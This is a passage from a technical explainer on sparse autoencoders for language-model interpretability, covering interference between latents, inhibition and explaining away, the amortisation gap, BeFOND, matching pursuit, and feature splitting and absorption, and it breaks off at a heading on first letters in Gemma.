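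*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an inner product under which all the directions in a dictionary are perpendicular. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) tested this kind of inner product on the activation vectors of 128 entities from Wikidata. Ordinary cosine similarities were high even between unrelated entities, because the vectors shared one dominant direction. With the new inner product, the angles between the vectors were centred near 90 degrees. This result is a good reason to remove a shared component before comparing vectors, but it doesn't show that the features never interfered.

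No inner product can make more than $m$ directions perpendicular in $m$ dimensions, so a model that stores more features than it has dimensions must have some overlap. Changing the inner product can move overlap from one pair of features to another, but the minimum average overlap given above holds for every inner product, given directions rescaled to length 1.

SAEs also offer a practical reason to use ordinary cosines. Yao and colleagues show that one can change the coordinates of the activations, the encoder and the decoder together without changing any latent's activation. But SAE training minimises ordinary squared distance, which only rotations and reflections preserve for every possible error. The ordinary dot product is therefore natural for describing how latents combine in a reconstruction, though a claim about the geometry of the language model itself needs more support.

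### Effective interference

Two directions can overlap strongly without the features ever meeting. Costa and Tolooshams therefore combine overlap with the latents' activations. Leaving out the decoder bias, the squared length of a reconstruction on one token is

$$|\hat{x}|^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_i z_j$$

if the decoder directions have length 1. The first sum is the squared length that the active latents would produce if they were all perpendicular. The second sum is the effect of their overlaps. If two latents are active at strength 2 and overlap by 0.1, the squared length is $4 + 4 + 0.8 = 8.8$.

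The effective interference of a pair is its average contribution over all tokens, before the factor of 2:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\; \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

Costa and Tolooshams split this into three factors:

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

The orientation $\rho_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$ is the overlap between the decoder directions of latents $i$ and $j$. The co-activation frequency $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of tokens on which both latents are active. The conditional magnitude $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations, $z_i z_j$, on those tokens.

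The factors can rank pairs very differently from cosine similarity:

| | Nearly parallel, rarely together | Slight overlap, often together |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap $\rho_{ij}$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Co-activation frequency $\pi_{ij}$ | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Conditional magnitude $M_{ij}$ | 4 | 4 |
| Effective interference $I_{ij}$ | 0.00032 | 0.02 |
| Average interaction when both are on | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The pair with the smaller overlap has about 60 times as much effective interference as the nearly parallel pair. But the nearly parallel latents interact eight times as strongly as the other pair when both are on, which happens on one token in 10,000. Explaining a particular token requires the separate factors, because the average doesn't show whether interactions are rare and strong or frequent and weak.

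Most pairs are active together even less often than the first pair in the table. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and 40 active per token, the average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. Cosine similarity ignores how often this happens, so it would rank pairs as effective interference does only if $\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$ were the same for every pair. Mutual coherence gives an upper limit on the size of effective interference, $|I_{ij}| \le \mu\,\pi_{ij} M_{ij}$, but this limit is far too high for most pairs if one near-duplicate pair sets $\mu$.

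### What does the sign mean?

Activations in these SAEs are never negative, so for latents that are active together, $I_{ij}$ has the same sign as their overlap. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive because they make the reconstruction vector longer, and negative values destructive because they make it shorter.

The sign of an interaction alone can't show whether it helps or harms the reconstruction. Suppose the activation vector is exactly $d_1 + d_2$, and the SAE correctly gives both latents an activation of 1. Their interaction is 0.5 if their directions overlap by 0.5 and −0.5 if they overlap by −0.5, but the reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Costa and Tolooshams note that, in general, the error also depends on how well the reconstruction lines up with the input. They also say that the sign implies nothing about causal relevance or the model's behaviour.

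A negative value means that two contributions partly cancel when the decoder adds them, after the encoder has fixed both activations, so it is not evidence of suppression. The strongest possible suppression, in which one latent always suppresses the other, would give an effective interference of zero, because $\pi_{ij}$ is 0 for latents that are never active together. The bird and machine latents for "crane" would also get zero if writers never used both meanings in one sentence.

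The measure also depends on how the SAE divides up the features. Suppose the SAE represents a feature of strength 2 with two identical latents, each active at strength 1. The squared length of the reconstruction is still 4, but the latents' separate contributions add up to 2. The measure counts the other 2 as constructive interference, even though there is only one feature and nothing in the model has interacted. Costa and Tolooshams accept this limit and say that effective interference describes latents in one decomposition, not the model's true concepts.

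### How one feature changes another latent's score

Effective interference is symmetric, but the effect of one feature on the detection of another need not be. A latent's score is $p_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, so adding an amount $c$ of feature $j$'s direction to the activation vector changes latent $i$'s score by

$$c\,(w_i \cdot d_j)$$

If $w_i \cdot d_j$ is negative, feature $j$ lowers the score of latent $i$. The reverse product, $w_j \cdot d_i$, can differ in size or even in sign. Unlike cosines, these products don't depend on the metric, because a change of coordinates that preserves the latents' activations also preserves $w_i \cdot d_j$.

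Take two latents whose decoder directions overlap by 0.6. If the SAE has tied weights, so that each encoder direction equals its decoder direction, every unit of feature $j$ adds 0.6 to latent $i$'s score. An SAE with separate encoder directions can avoid this by using

$$w_i = \frac{d_i - 0.6\, d_j}{0.64}$$

Then $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ and $w_i \cdot d_j = 0$, so latent $i$ responds fully to its own feature and does not respond to feature $j$, although the decoder directions overlap by 0.6.

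To do this, the encoder direction has to differ from the decoder direction, and the cosine between them falls to 0.8. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found the same pattern in an SAE trained on vectors that represent whole texts. The average cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.57, and it tended to be lower for latents with close neighbours.

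This solution can create what looks like suppression by a third feature. Suppose $d_k$ is perpendicular to $d_i$ but overlaps with $d_j$ by 0.5. Then $w_i \cdot d_k = -0.3/0.64 \approx -0.47$, so each unit of feature $k$ lowers latent $i$'s score by almost half a unit. This happens only because the encoder subtracts feature $j$'s direction, which feature $k$ partly shares. Someone who added feature $k$ to the activations could easily conclude that it inhibits feature $i$, when the effect comes entirely from the SAE's encoder.

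Decoder similarity and encoder similarity therefore measure different things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for using decoder cosines to find redundant latents, because sparsity pressure alone can make encoder directions resemble each other. That makes sense for testing whether two latents add the same thing to the reconstruction, but decoder cosines don't show whether either latent will activate. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose decoder directions closely match a known feature but which almost never activate for it, because other latents outrank them.

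### Four ways to handle cross-talk

When latent $i$ is active, its activation equals its score. Costa and Tolooshams write the activation vector as the reconstruction plus an error $r$, and substitute this into the score. Again leaving out the decoder bias, this gives

$$(1 - w_i \cdot d_i)\, z_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j + b_i + w_i \cdot r$$

The sum is the cross-talk, which is what the other active latents' directions add in total to latent $i$'s score, and something else must balance it. Costa and Tolooshams assume that the activations are close to optimal for the latents the SAE has selected. This makes $w_i \cdot r$ small if the encoder and decoder directions are parallel. They then work out what happens as the SAE gets more freedom.

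With tied weights of length 1 and no encoder bias, $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ and the left side is zero, so the cross-talk must also be zero. When the active latents occur together in enough different proportions, the cross-talk can be zero only if their directions are perpendicular. This constraint applies only to latents that are active together, so other latents can still overlap. Costa and Tolooshams prove that, for two active latents, a sufficiently small training step moves a nonzero overlap towards zero unless both latents contribute identically to the reconstruction.

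An encoder bias can offset the average interference without removing the overlap. Suppose latent $i$ should have an average activation of 2 when it is on, and the other latents add 0.5 to its score on average. A bias of −0.5 corrects the average, but it can't correct each token separately. If the feature occurs at strength 2 with no other feature present to suppress it, its latent still activates at only 1.5.

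The SAE can also adjust the encoder's gain, which is the length of $w_i$. In the same example, a gain of 0.8 turns the average score of 2.5 into 2. If the cross-talk were −0.5 instead, the gain would have to be about 1.33. The gain is also right only on average, because cross-talk varies from token to token.

The fourth way is to use different directions for the encoder and decoder, as in the example with $w_i \cdot d_j = 0$. The best encoder direction for a latent depends on which other latents are active, but the SAE has to use the same direction for every token, so it can only approximate the best one. This contributes to the amortisation gap.

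### What happens in trained SAEs?

Costa and Tolooshams tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768 dimensions. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on its layer 8 activations, each with 16,384 latents and roughly 40 active per token. Matryoshka SAEs must also be able to reconstruct the input from only the first part of their dictionary. For each type, they compared tied weights, tied weights with a bias, a gain or both, and separate encoder directions.

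During training, the overlap between decoder directions increased across the whole dictionary, while effective interference rose at first and then fell. Both measures used squared values, so positive and negative terms could not cancel. The fall means that latents that were active together interfered less, although cosines alone would have suggested that interference was getting worse. This fits the prediction that training separates such latents, though it doesn't prove that this is the only cause.

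In the most constrained SAEs, feature pairs that were often or strongly active together had overlaps near zero or slightly negative. More of these pairs had positive overlaps in SAEs with a bias, a gain or separate encoder directions. In the SAEs with separate encoders, the products $w_i \cdot d_j$ for such pairs were still close to zero, so the encoder largely kept one feature from affecting the other's score even though their decoder directions overlapped.

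The learned biases and gains were also close to the values the theory predicts from the average cross-talk. The typical difference was 0.03 to 0.06 for TopK and BatchTopK, and 0.11 to 0.15 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU, where the assumption about near-optimal activations was less accurate.

Costa and Tolooshams measured the interactions as a share of reconstruction energy, the average squared length of the reconstruction. In the SAEs with separate encoders, the positive and negative terms added up to roughly 40–50% of this energy when their signs were ignored, and the net share after cancellation was about 15–25%. For example, with a total of 45% and a net share of 20%, positive interactions would add 32.5% and negative ones would subtract 12.5%. The tied SAEs had a smaller net share, partly because large positive and negative terms cancelled, especially with JumpReLU.

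These percentages don't measure how much interference harms reconstruction. The TopK SAE with separate encoders had more constructive interference than the tied version, yet it left less of the variance unexplained (8.3% compared with 11.8%). Adding only a bias to the tied version lowered its unexplained variance to 8.6%. The measure also can't distinguish overlap between distinct features from overlap between latents that split a single feature, so some of the constructive interference may come from splitting.

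Costa and Tolooshams also found a similar overall pattern for images of handwritten digits and for public SAEs that others had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The public SAEs generally had even more effective interference, but their training differed in too many ways to identify the reason.

Measurements of individual pairs are much less reliable than these totals. Yao and colleagues argue that the geometry of one trained network describes only that network unless it is stable across training runs. When Costa and Tolooshams repeated some of their training runs with different random starting points, the overall trends in overlap and effective interference were stable, but the dictionaries were not. Only 24.8% of JumpReLU latents, 8.9% of TopK latents and 3.1% of Matryoshka latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine above 0.9. An interaction measured between a particular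 bird latent and machine latent may therefore have no equivalent in another SAE trained on the same model.

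## Can one latent switch another off on the same input?

In most SAEs, no latent can switch another off, because each latent's activation depends only on its own weighted sum of the numbers in the input $x$. This is true of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs once a fixed threshold has replaced the ranking, and Gated SAEs whose two encoder parts share their directions.

A feature in the input can still lower a latent's score, because $w_i \cdot d_j$ can be negative, but the latent that tracks that feature does not cause this. Suppose the bird latent is off on sentences about building sites. Deleting the machine latent from a ReLU SAE and encoding the same sentences again would not change the bird latent's activations.

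### Competition for places in TopK

TopK is the exception, because it keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores active. Suppose $k = 32$ and the 32nd-highest score is 2.1. If an inactive latent's score rises from 1.5 to 2.3, that latent becomes active and the one at 2.1 switches off. The other 31 active latents keep the same activations.

TopK keeps the latents with the highest scores, regardless of whether their decoder directions overlap. A latent for French text could therefore displace a latent for commas even if their decoder directions were perpendicular. The latents that stay active keep their full scores, including any part that comes from overlap with other features, so TopK removes a false activation only if enough other latents outrank it.

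Steering a model and then reading the result through a TopK SAE can make it look as though one latent inhibits another in the model. Adding a vector raises the scores of several latents, which then outrank unrelated latents near the bottom of the top k and switch them off. Comparing scores instead of activations avoids this mistake, since a latent that has only been outranked keeps the same score.

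### Inhibition in sparse coding

Sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend, has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the activations that minimise

$$\tfrac12 \Big|x - \sum_j z_j d_j\Big|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The locally competitive algorithm of Rozell and colleagues (2008) does this with a network in which active units inhibit the units they overlap with. Each unit has an internal state $u_i$ and an activation $z_i$. In a version that allows only positive activations, one step of the algorithm is

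$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\Big(d_i \cdot x - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j\Big), \qquad z_i = \max(u_i - \lambda,\, 0)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term is the evidence for the unit's feature, and the second makes the state decay. The sum is the inhibition. A unit above its threshold lowers the state of every unit whose direction overlaps positively with its own, in proportion to the overlap and to its activation. Perpendicular units don't affect each other, and units with negative overlap raise each other's states.

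Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6, and the input equals the first. A ReLU encoder with tied weights and no bias gives activations of 1 and 0.6, so the second feature is active even though it isn't in the input. If the algorithm instead starts from zero with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the second unit's activation reaches 0.23 after two steps. By then the first unit is at 0.59 and still rising, and it inhibits the second until the second switches off at the tenth step. The first settles at 0.9, which is 0.1 too low because the L1 penalty causes shrinkage, as it does in an SAE.

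A fixed threshold of 0.7 would also remove the false activation of 0.6. But if the second feature is present alone at strength 0.65, its latent scores 0.65 and the threshold removes that too. Inhibition keeps it because no stronger overlapping latent is active to switch it off. A threshold of 0.62 would handle both cases, but it would fail when the first feature occurs at strength 1.2 and gives the second latent a score of 0.72.

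This effect is called explaining away. The second direction's dot product with the input stays at 0.6, but once the first unit accounts for the input, that 0.6 is no longer evidence for a second feature.

### Picking latents one at a time

Matching pursuit is another way to make latents depend on one another. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the selection on the residual, which is what remains of the input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe a matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) as a TopK SAE that selects its $k$ latents in series instead of in parallel. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that after each subtraction the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used. A latent that had a large dot product only because it overlapped with that direction therefore loses that part of its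 dot product.

The table compares these methods for the same two directions. Each cell gives the activations of the first and second latents. The last column uses $\lambda$ close to zero to leave out shrinkage.

| True strengths | Tied ReLU | Threshold of 0.7 | TopK, $k=1$ | Matching pursuit, two picks | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 and 0.65 | 0.39, 0.65 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.65 | 0, 0.65 | 0, 0.65 |
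| 1 and 0.5 | 1.3, 1.1 | 1.3, 1.1 | 1.3, 0 | 1.3, 0.32 | 1, 0.5 |

When both features are present, TopK with $k=1$ drops the weaker one, while $k=2$ would give the same result as ReLU. Matching pursuit finds both, but it includes part of the second feature's strength in the first latent's activation because it never revises that activation after selecting the second latent. This makes the second latent's activation of 0.32 too low, which someone might mistake for suppression by the model.

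### What a single projection can't compute

The table understates what SAEs can do because it assumes tied weights. With only two features, encoder directions separate from the decoder directions remove the cross-talk and give the right answer in all three rows without inhibition.

This stops working when there are more features than dimensions. Add a third direction to the same plane, perpendicular to the first, so that $d_2 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_3$. Whatever encoder direction the second latent has,

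$$w_2 \cdot d_2 = 0.6\,(w_2 \cdot d_1) + 0.8\,(w_2 \cdot d_3)$$

For feature 2 at strength 1 to contribute 1 to its latent's score, at least one of the other two products must be 0.71 or more. Feature 1 or feature 3, at strength 1.4, then gives the second latent at least as high a score as feature 2 does at strength 1. No bias or threshold can separate these two cases, but sparse coding can because it compares whole explanations of the input. It could explain an input equal to $d_2$ with the second latent alone, for a total activation of 1, or with the first and third together, for a total of 1.4. The penalty favours using the second latent alone. That choice would be wrong if features 1 and 3 were both present at those strengths, since they would produce exactly the same input.

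Vafaii, Rao and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They assume that each feature is on or off independently of the others, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are on, plus random noise. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, then no function of a single projection of the activation vector gives, for every input, the correct probability that the feature is on.

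The reason is easiest to see with two features and noise of variance 1. Moving the input changes the log-odds of feature 1 fastest in the direction

$$d_1 - s(x)\, d_2$$

where $s(x)$ is the amount by which the probability of feature 2 falls if one assumes that feature 1 is on. This is explaining away expressed as a number. If $x$ makes it obvious whether feature 2 is present, $s(x)$ is close to zero and only $d_1$ matters. If feature 2 is in doubt, part of its direction has to be subtracted. The best direction therefore changes with the input, but an encoder has to use the same one every time.

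They illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. Each has a prior probability of 10%. Rain wets both the lawn and the roof, while the sprinkler wets only the lawn. If the lawn is wet and the roof reading is ambiguous, each explanation has a probability of 29%. If the roof is clearly wet and the lawn reading is the same, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%.

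An inference method with inhibition put the sprinkler's probability at 23% in the ambiguous case and 2% when the roof was wet. The best single-projection encoder put it at 14% and 6%. This encoder also lowered the sprinkler's probability when the roof was wet, even though neither of its outputs affects the other. It used a negative weight on the roof reading, which was a reasonable compromise on average but made the sprinkler's probability far too low in the ambiguous case. Similarly, one SAE latent's activation can fall as the evidence for another rises, even if the two latents don't interact.

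The proposition covers ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK with a fixed threshold and Gated SAEs with shared directions. It doesn't cover TopK, so it leaves open whether TopK computes the right probabilities. It also doesn't quantify the error. A second result shows that inhibition eventually gets closer to the correct probabilities, on average, than any single-projection encoder if the overlaps aren't too strong. A sufficient condition is that all the directions have the same length and that this length is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise. With stronger overlaps, the inference can have several stable outcomes, one for each competing explanation, so which latent ends up active may depend on the starting point.

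### The amortisation gap

Researchers call an SAE's encoder amortised because it learns one fixed rule during training instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the activations this encoder gives and the best ones an unrestricted method could find. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, even where the features are recoverable according to compressed sensing theory. An encoder with $N$ latents computes $N$ scores, but they are confined to $M$ dimensions because all of them are linear functions of the same $M$ numbers. A nonlinear rule that treats each score separately can't restore the remaining dimensions.

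To see how much this matters, they generated data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They compared a ReLU SAE, an SAE with an MLP encoder, and sparse coding, which optimises the activations separately for each input, and measured the correlation between inferred and true activations. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. When the true dictionary was given, the MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the ReLU SAE's encoder, and sparse coding scored higher still. The gap was larger in a test with 1,000 features.

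The MLP result suggests that a lack of inhibition is not itself the problem. An MLP encoder has no inhibition between latents, but its hidden layer combines evidence from several projections before computing each latent, which lets it approximate explaining away in one pass.

The same thing happened with a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE, an MLP encoder and a version of the locally competitive algorithm on GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. They had GPT-4o write an explanation of each of 500 latents per method and tested whether the explanation predicted where the latent was active. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the competitive algorithm, so inhibition did not make the latents easier to interpret in this test. The comparison is rough, since the competitive algorithm used about 19 latents per token and the SAE about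 36. The competitive algorithm also had a somewhat higher reconstruction error (0.070 compared with 0.061), and O'Neill and colleagues think they trained it poorly.

### BeFOND: inhibition with a new learning rule

The strongest results for inhibition come from BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues propose. It has a dictionary but no encoder. For each latent, it estimates a probability $r_i$ that the feature is on, and repeatedly updates the log-odds $u_i$ of that probability. With noise of variance 1, the rate of change is

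$$\dot u_i = d_i \cdot x - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, r_j - \tfrac12 |d_i|^2 - \beta\,(u_i - u_{0,i})$$

The first two terms are the evidence and inhibition terms from the locally competitive algorithm, with probabilities in place of activations. The third is a fixed penalty for turning the latent on, and the last pulls the log-odds back towards a starting value $u_{0,i}$.

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns, separately from inhibition. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature that is on in one input in 1,000 contributes to the gradient 100 times less often than one that is on in one input in ten, so its decoder direction improves about 100 times more slowly. BeFOND's learning rule divides out this factor. Any comparison of BeFOND with an ordinary SAE therefore measures the combined effect of inhibition and the new learning rule.

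They tested inhibition separately, using 4,096 latents on artificial data with 16,384 known features. To increase the overlap between features, they reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. They trained BeFOND with and without the interactions between latents, using the same settings at each size, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Removing the interactions lowered the score more as overlap grew. With 256 dimensions, the score was 0.28 without interactions and 0.69 with the suppressive ones. With only the interactions by which latents raise one another, almost every latent turned on and the score was again 0.28.

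The ablation shows that BeFOND needs inhibition, but inhibition would add less to an ordinary SAE than the ablation suggests. At 256 dimensions, BatchTopK scored 0.49, JumpReLU 0.56 and a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty 0.58, all without any interaction between latents after training. Their learned thresholds and encoder directions partly do what inhibition does, and BeFOND has no substitute for them when its interactions are removed. The ablation also used only one training run per setting.

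Matching pursuit gives some independent support, since it doesn't use BeFOND's learning rule. As the number of dimensions fell from 1,536 to 256, its score fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, while JumpReLU's fell from 0.74 to 0.56. But the ReLU SAE was just as stable, falling from 0.60 to 0.58, so stability under overlap doesn't prove that latents compete usefully.

A further test had as many latents as features, in 768 dimensions. BeFOND scored 0.90, matching pursuit 0.81, BatchTopK 0.54 and JumpReLU 0.48. Most of BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK and JumpReLU came from training failures that could be fixed without making latents inhibit one another. About half of JumpReLU's latents were dead. When the researchers replaced dead latents during training and adjusted the target sparsity and learning rate, JumpReLU rose to 0.86, and similar changes raised BatchTopK to 0.81. BeFOND kept a clearer lead at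 detecting the rarest quarter of features, where its learning rule should help most.

### Is inhibition responsible for the gains on Gemma?

Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One of their benchmarks, RAVEL, tests whether an intervention on the latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city belongs to, without changing its other attributes. Another tests how accurately a single latent can detect a concept, averaged over 113 tasks. With 524,288 latents, the results were:

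| Method | Do latents inhibit one another? | RAVEL | Detection accuracy, one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Yes | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| BatchTopK | No | 0.748 | 0.773 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | No | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | No | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| Mean-field inference with Adam | Yes | 0.685 | 0.751 |

Gemma Scope is a set of SAEs that Google released for this model. Its SAEs of this size were trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 50 million for the other methods, though their input activations were not rescaled in the same way. BeFOND's advantage on RAVEL was substantial and held at every dictionary size. Its advantage on detection was small and almost disappeared when a classifier could use five latents (0.817 compared with 0.814 for BatchTopK).

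The last row, mean-field inference, is the best available check on where the gain comes from. It also refines its estimates over repeated steps and discounts evidence that overlapping latents already explain, but it learns the dictionary with Adam, the standard optimiser for SAEs. It scored below every other method in the table on both measures, so inhibition with ordinary dictionary learning was worse here than no inhibition.

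That suggests BeFOND's learning rule is responsible, but not conclusively. The two methods also differ in other ways, including the number of inference steps, and the mean-field version needed special measures to keep its training stable. The mean-field version did fairly well on the artificial data with as many latents as features, scoring 0.78. Nobody has trained BeFOND on Gemma with its learning rule intact and its inhibition removed, which would separate the effects of the learning rule from those of inhibition.

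One result suggests that inference itself contributes. With the trained dictionary fixed, RAVEL scores generally improved as BeFOND ran more inference steps, up to 40, while detection was best after only a few. Latents can inhibit one another at each step, so we would expect this improvement if inhibition helps separate attributes of the same entity. But more steps also bring the rest of the calculation closer to its final values, which could also explain the improvement. BeFOND already takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

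### Is the dictionary the real bottleneck?

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better inference fixes SAEs, as it should if they fail mainly because their encoders can't explain away. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial data in which only certain combinations of features occurred, and the SAEs did badly on new combinations. Keeping the SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with FISTA, a fast iterative method for the same kind of L1 problem that the locally competitive algorithm solves, didn't close the gap. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried, so the inference method was good enough. The SAE's decoder directions were wrong, so competition between them couldn't recover the right features.

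Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the limiting factor. The BeFOND ablation doesn't contradict this, because it removed inhibition both during and after training. During training, an SAE's activations determine how each decoder direction changes. If the second latent in the earlier example is wrongly active at 0.6 whenever feature 1 is present, training adjusts its direction to fit inputs that don't contain its feature. Inhibition could prevent this during training, but adding it afterwards doesn't repair the dictionary.

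Iterative inference during training isn't always enough either. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA while learning the dictionary, they got better directions than an SAE's at small scale, but both methods failed when there were many features. The mean-field results on Gemma fit this pattern. All this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers, since Klindt co-wrote the work on the amortisation gap, BeFOND and *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

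Results on language models are mixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that running inference separately for each input, with a learned dictionary, detected concepts better than TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tested with Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia-70M, this method was the only unsupervised one that did better than a classifier on the raw activations. But Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), as described by Vafaii and colleagues, found that refining the activations of a trained BatchTopK SAE improved its reconstructions and hardly changed how well its latents detected concepts.

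Matching pursuit has had a similar record. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by Costa, Fel and colleagues, introduced MP-SAEs, which capture hierarchical features and let researchers change the number of active latents after training. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* tested MP-SAEs on activations from DINOv2, an image model, and found that their reconstruction error kept falling as they selected more latents, which other SAEs don't guarantee. In 2025, Chanin, who later worked on BeFOND, trained MP-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. They again reconstructed the activations better than ordinary SAEs, but their latents were worse at detecting concepts and training took much longer. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical interpretability work.

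## Can one latent take another's place while the dictionary is trained?

In most SAEs, one latent cannot switch off another on a single input, but training can have a similar effect by changing the weights. A latent may stop firing on some tokens because another latent has come to represent them, and some features never get a latent.

### When one latent becomes several

In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE in which two of about 16,000 latents were for tokens that start with L, one for lowercase and one for capitals.

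To detect splits, they train classifiers on the best latent, the best two, the best three and so on, and compare their F1 scores. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it catches). If adding a latent raises the score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. For L, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one added less than 0.01.

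The two latents in a split like this still cover the concept together, but other splits are harder to interpret. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Their SAEs split a simple two-way distinction, whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence, into ten or more latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of sentences with no clear meaning in common. They resembled one another across random seeds and training sets more than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain them. Finding more latents for a concept is therefore not proof that the model itself makes finer distinctions.

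### Why does a general latent fall silent?

Absorption is a more misleading form of splitting. The general latent remains and seems to track its concept, but it does not activate on particular cases that a more specific latent now represents.

Suppose a model has a feature for birds and another for cranes, with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1. Every crane is a bird, so the crane feature (the child) is on only when the bird feature (the parent) is on. Each feature has strength 1 when it is on.

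The obvious solution is to give each feature a latent whose encoder and decoder both use the feature's direction. On text about cranes, both latents then fire. Chanin and colleagues compare this with a family of alternatives, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad w_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

The crane latent's decoder now includes part of the bird direction, and the bird latent's encoder subtracts part of the crane direction. The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$:

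| Input | Bird latent | Crane latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (another bird) | $1$ | $0$ | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ (a crane) | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ |

The sparsity cost does change. If the bird feature occurs alone with probability $P_1$ and with the crane feature with probability $P_{12}$, the average sum of activations is

$$P_1 + (2-\delta)P_{12}$$

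With $P_1 = 0.20$ and $P_{12} = 0.05$, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers an L1 penalty. The average number of active latents, which an L0 penalty penalises, also falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but only when the bird latent switches off completely.

This calculation assumes the crane latent's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. If all decoder directions must have length 1, the crane latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to represent both features. This is still less than the total activation of 2 that separate latents need, so absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty.

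The bird latent's own encoder weights, not the crane latent, keep it inactive on text about cranes. With $\delta = 1$, its score on that text is $(f_1 - f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 0$. The bird feature is certainly present here, so this also differs from explaining away, where a latent is inactive because its feature is probably absent.

### Isolating the cause in toy models

To test whether co-occurrence causes absorption, Chanin and colleagues built data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was on 25% of the time and each of the others 5%. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered them perfectly. They then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was on, without changing how often feature 1 occurred overall. Feature 0's latent stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of feature 1's latent became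 a mixture of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features stayed correct. Only the co-occurrence had changed, so it must have caused the absorption.

Absorption was only partial when the parent feature's strength varied. When both features had strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's latent 0.22, about a fifth of the parent feature's true strength. The parent's latent fell to 0.12 when the parent feature's strength was 0.9, and to zero when it was 0.75. These figures fit a child latent that has a decoder direction of length 1 and always adds about 0.78 of the parent feature, leaving the parent's latent to supply the rest.

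The child feature doesn't have to depend completely on the parent. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 if both features were present and at 1 if only the parent was.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. The SAE was limited to an average of two active latents per input, and the data had 12 features. From the probabilities they give, an average of 2.14 features were active per input, so using a separate latent for each would have exceeded the limit. If the child's latent also represents the parent, the average number of active latents falls to 1.90, which is within the limit. Absorption therefore improved the reconstruction, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would happen if the limit were high enough for separate latents.

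### First letters in Gemma

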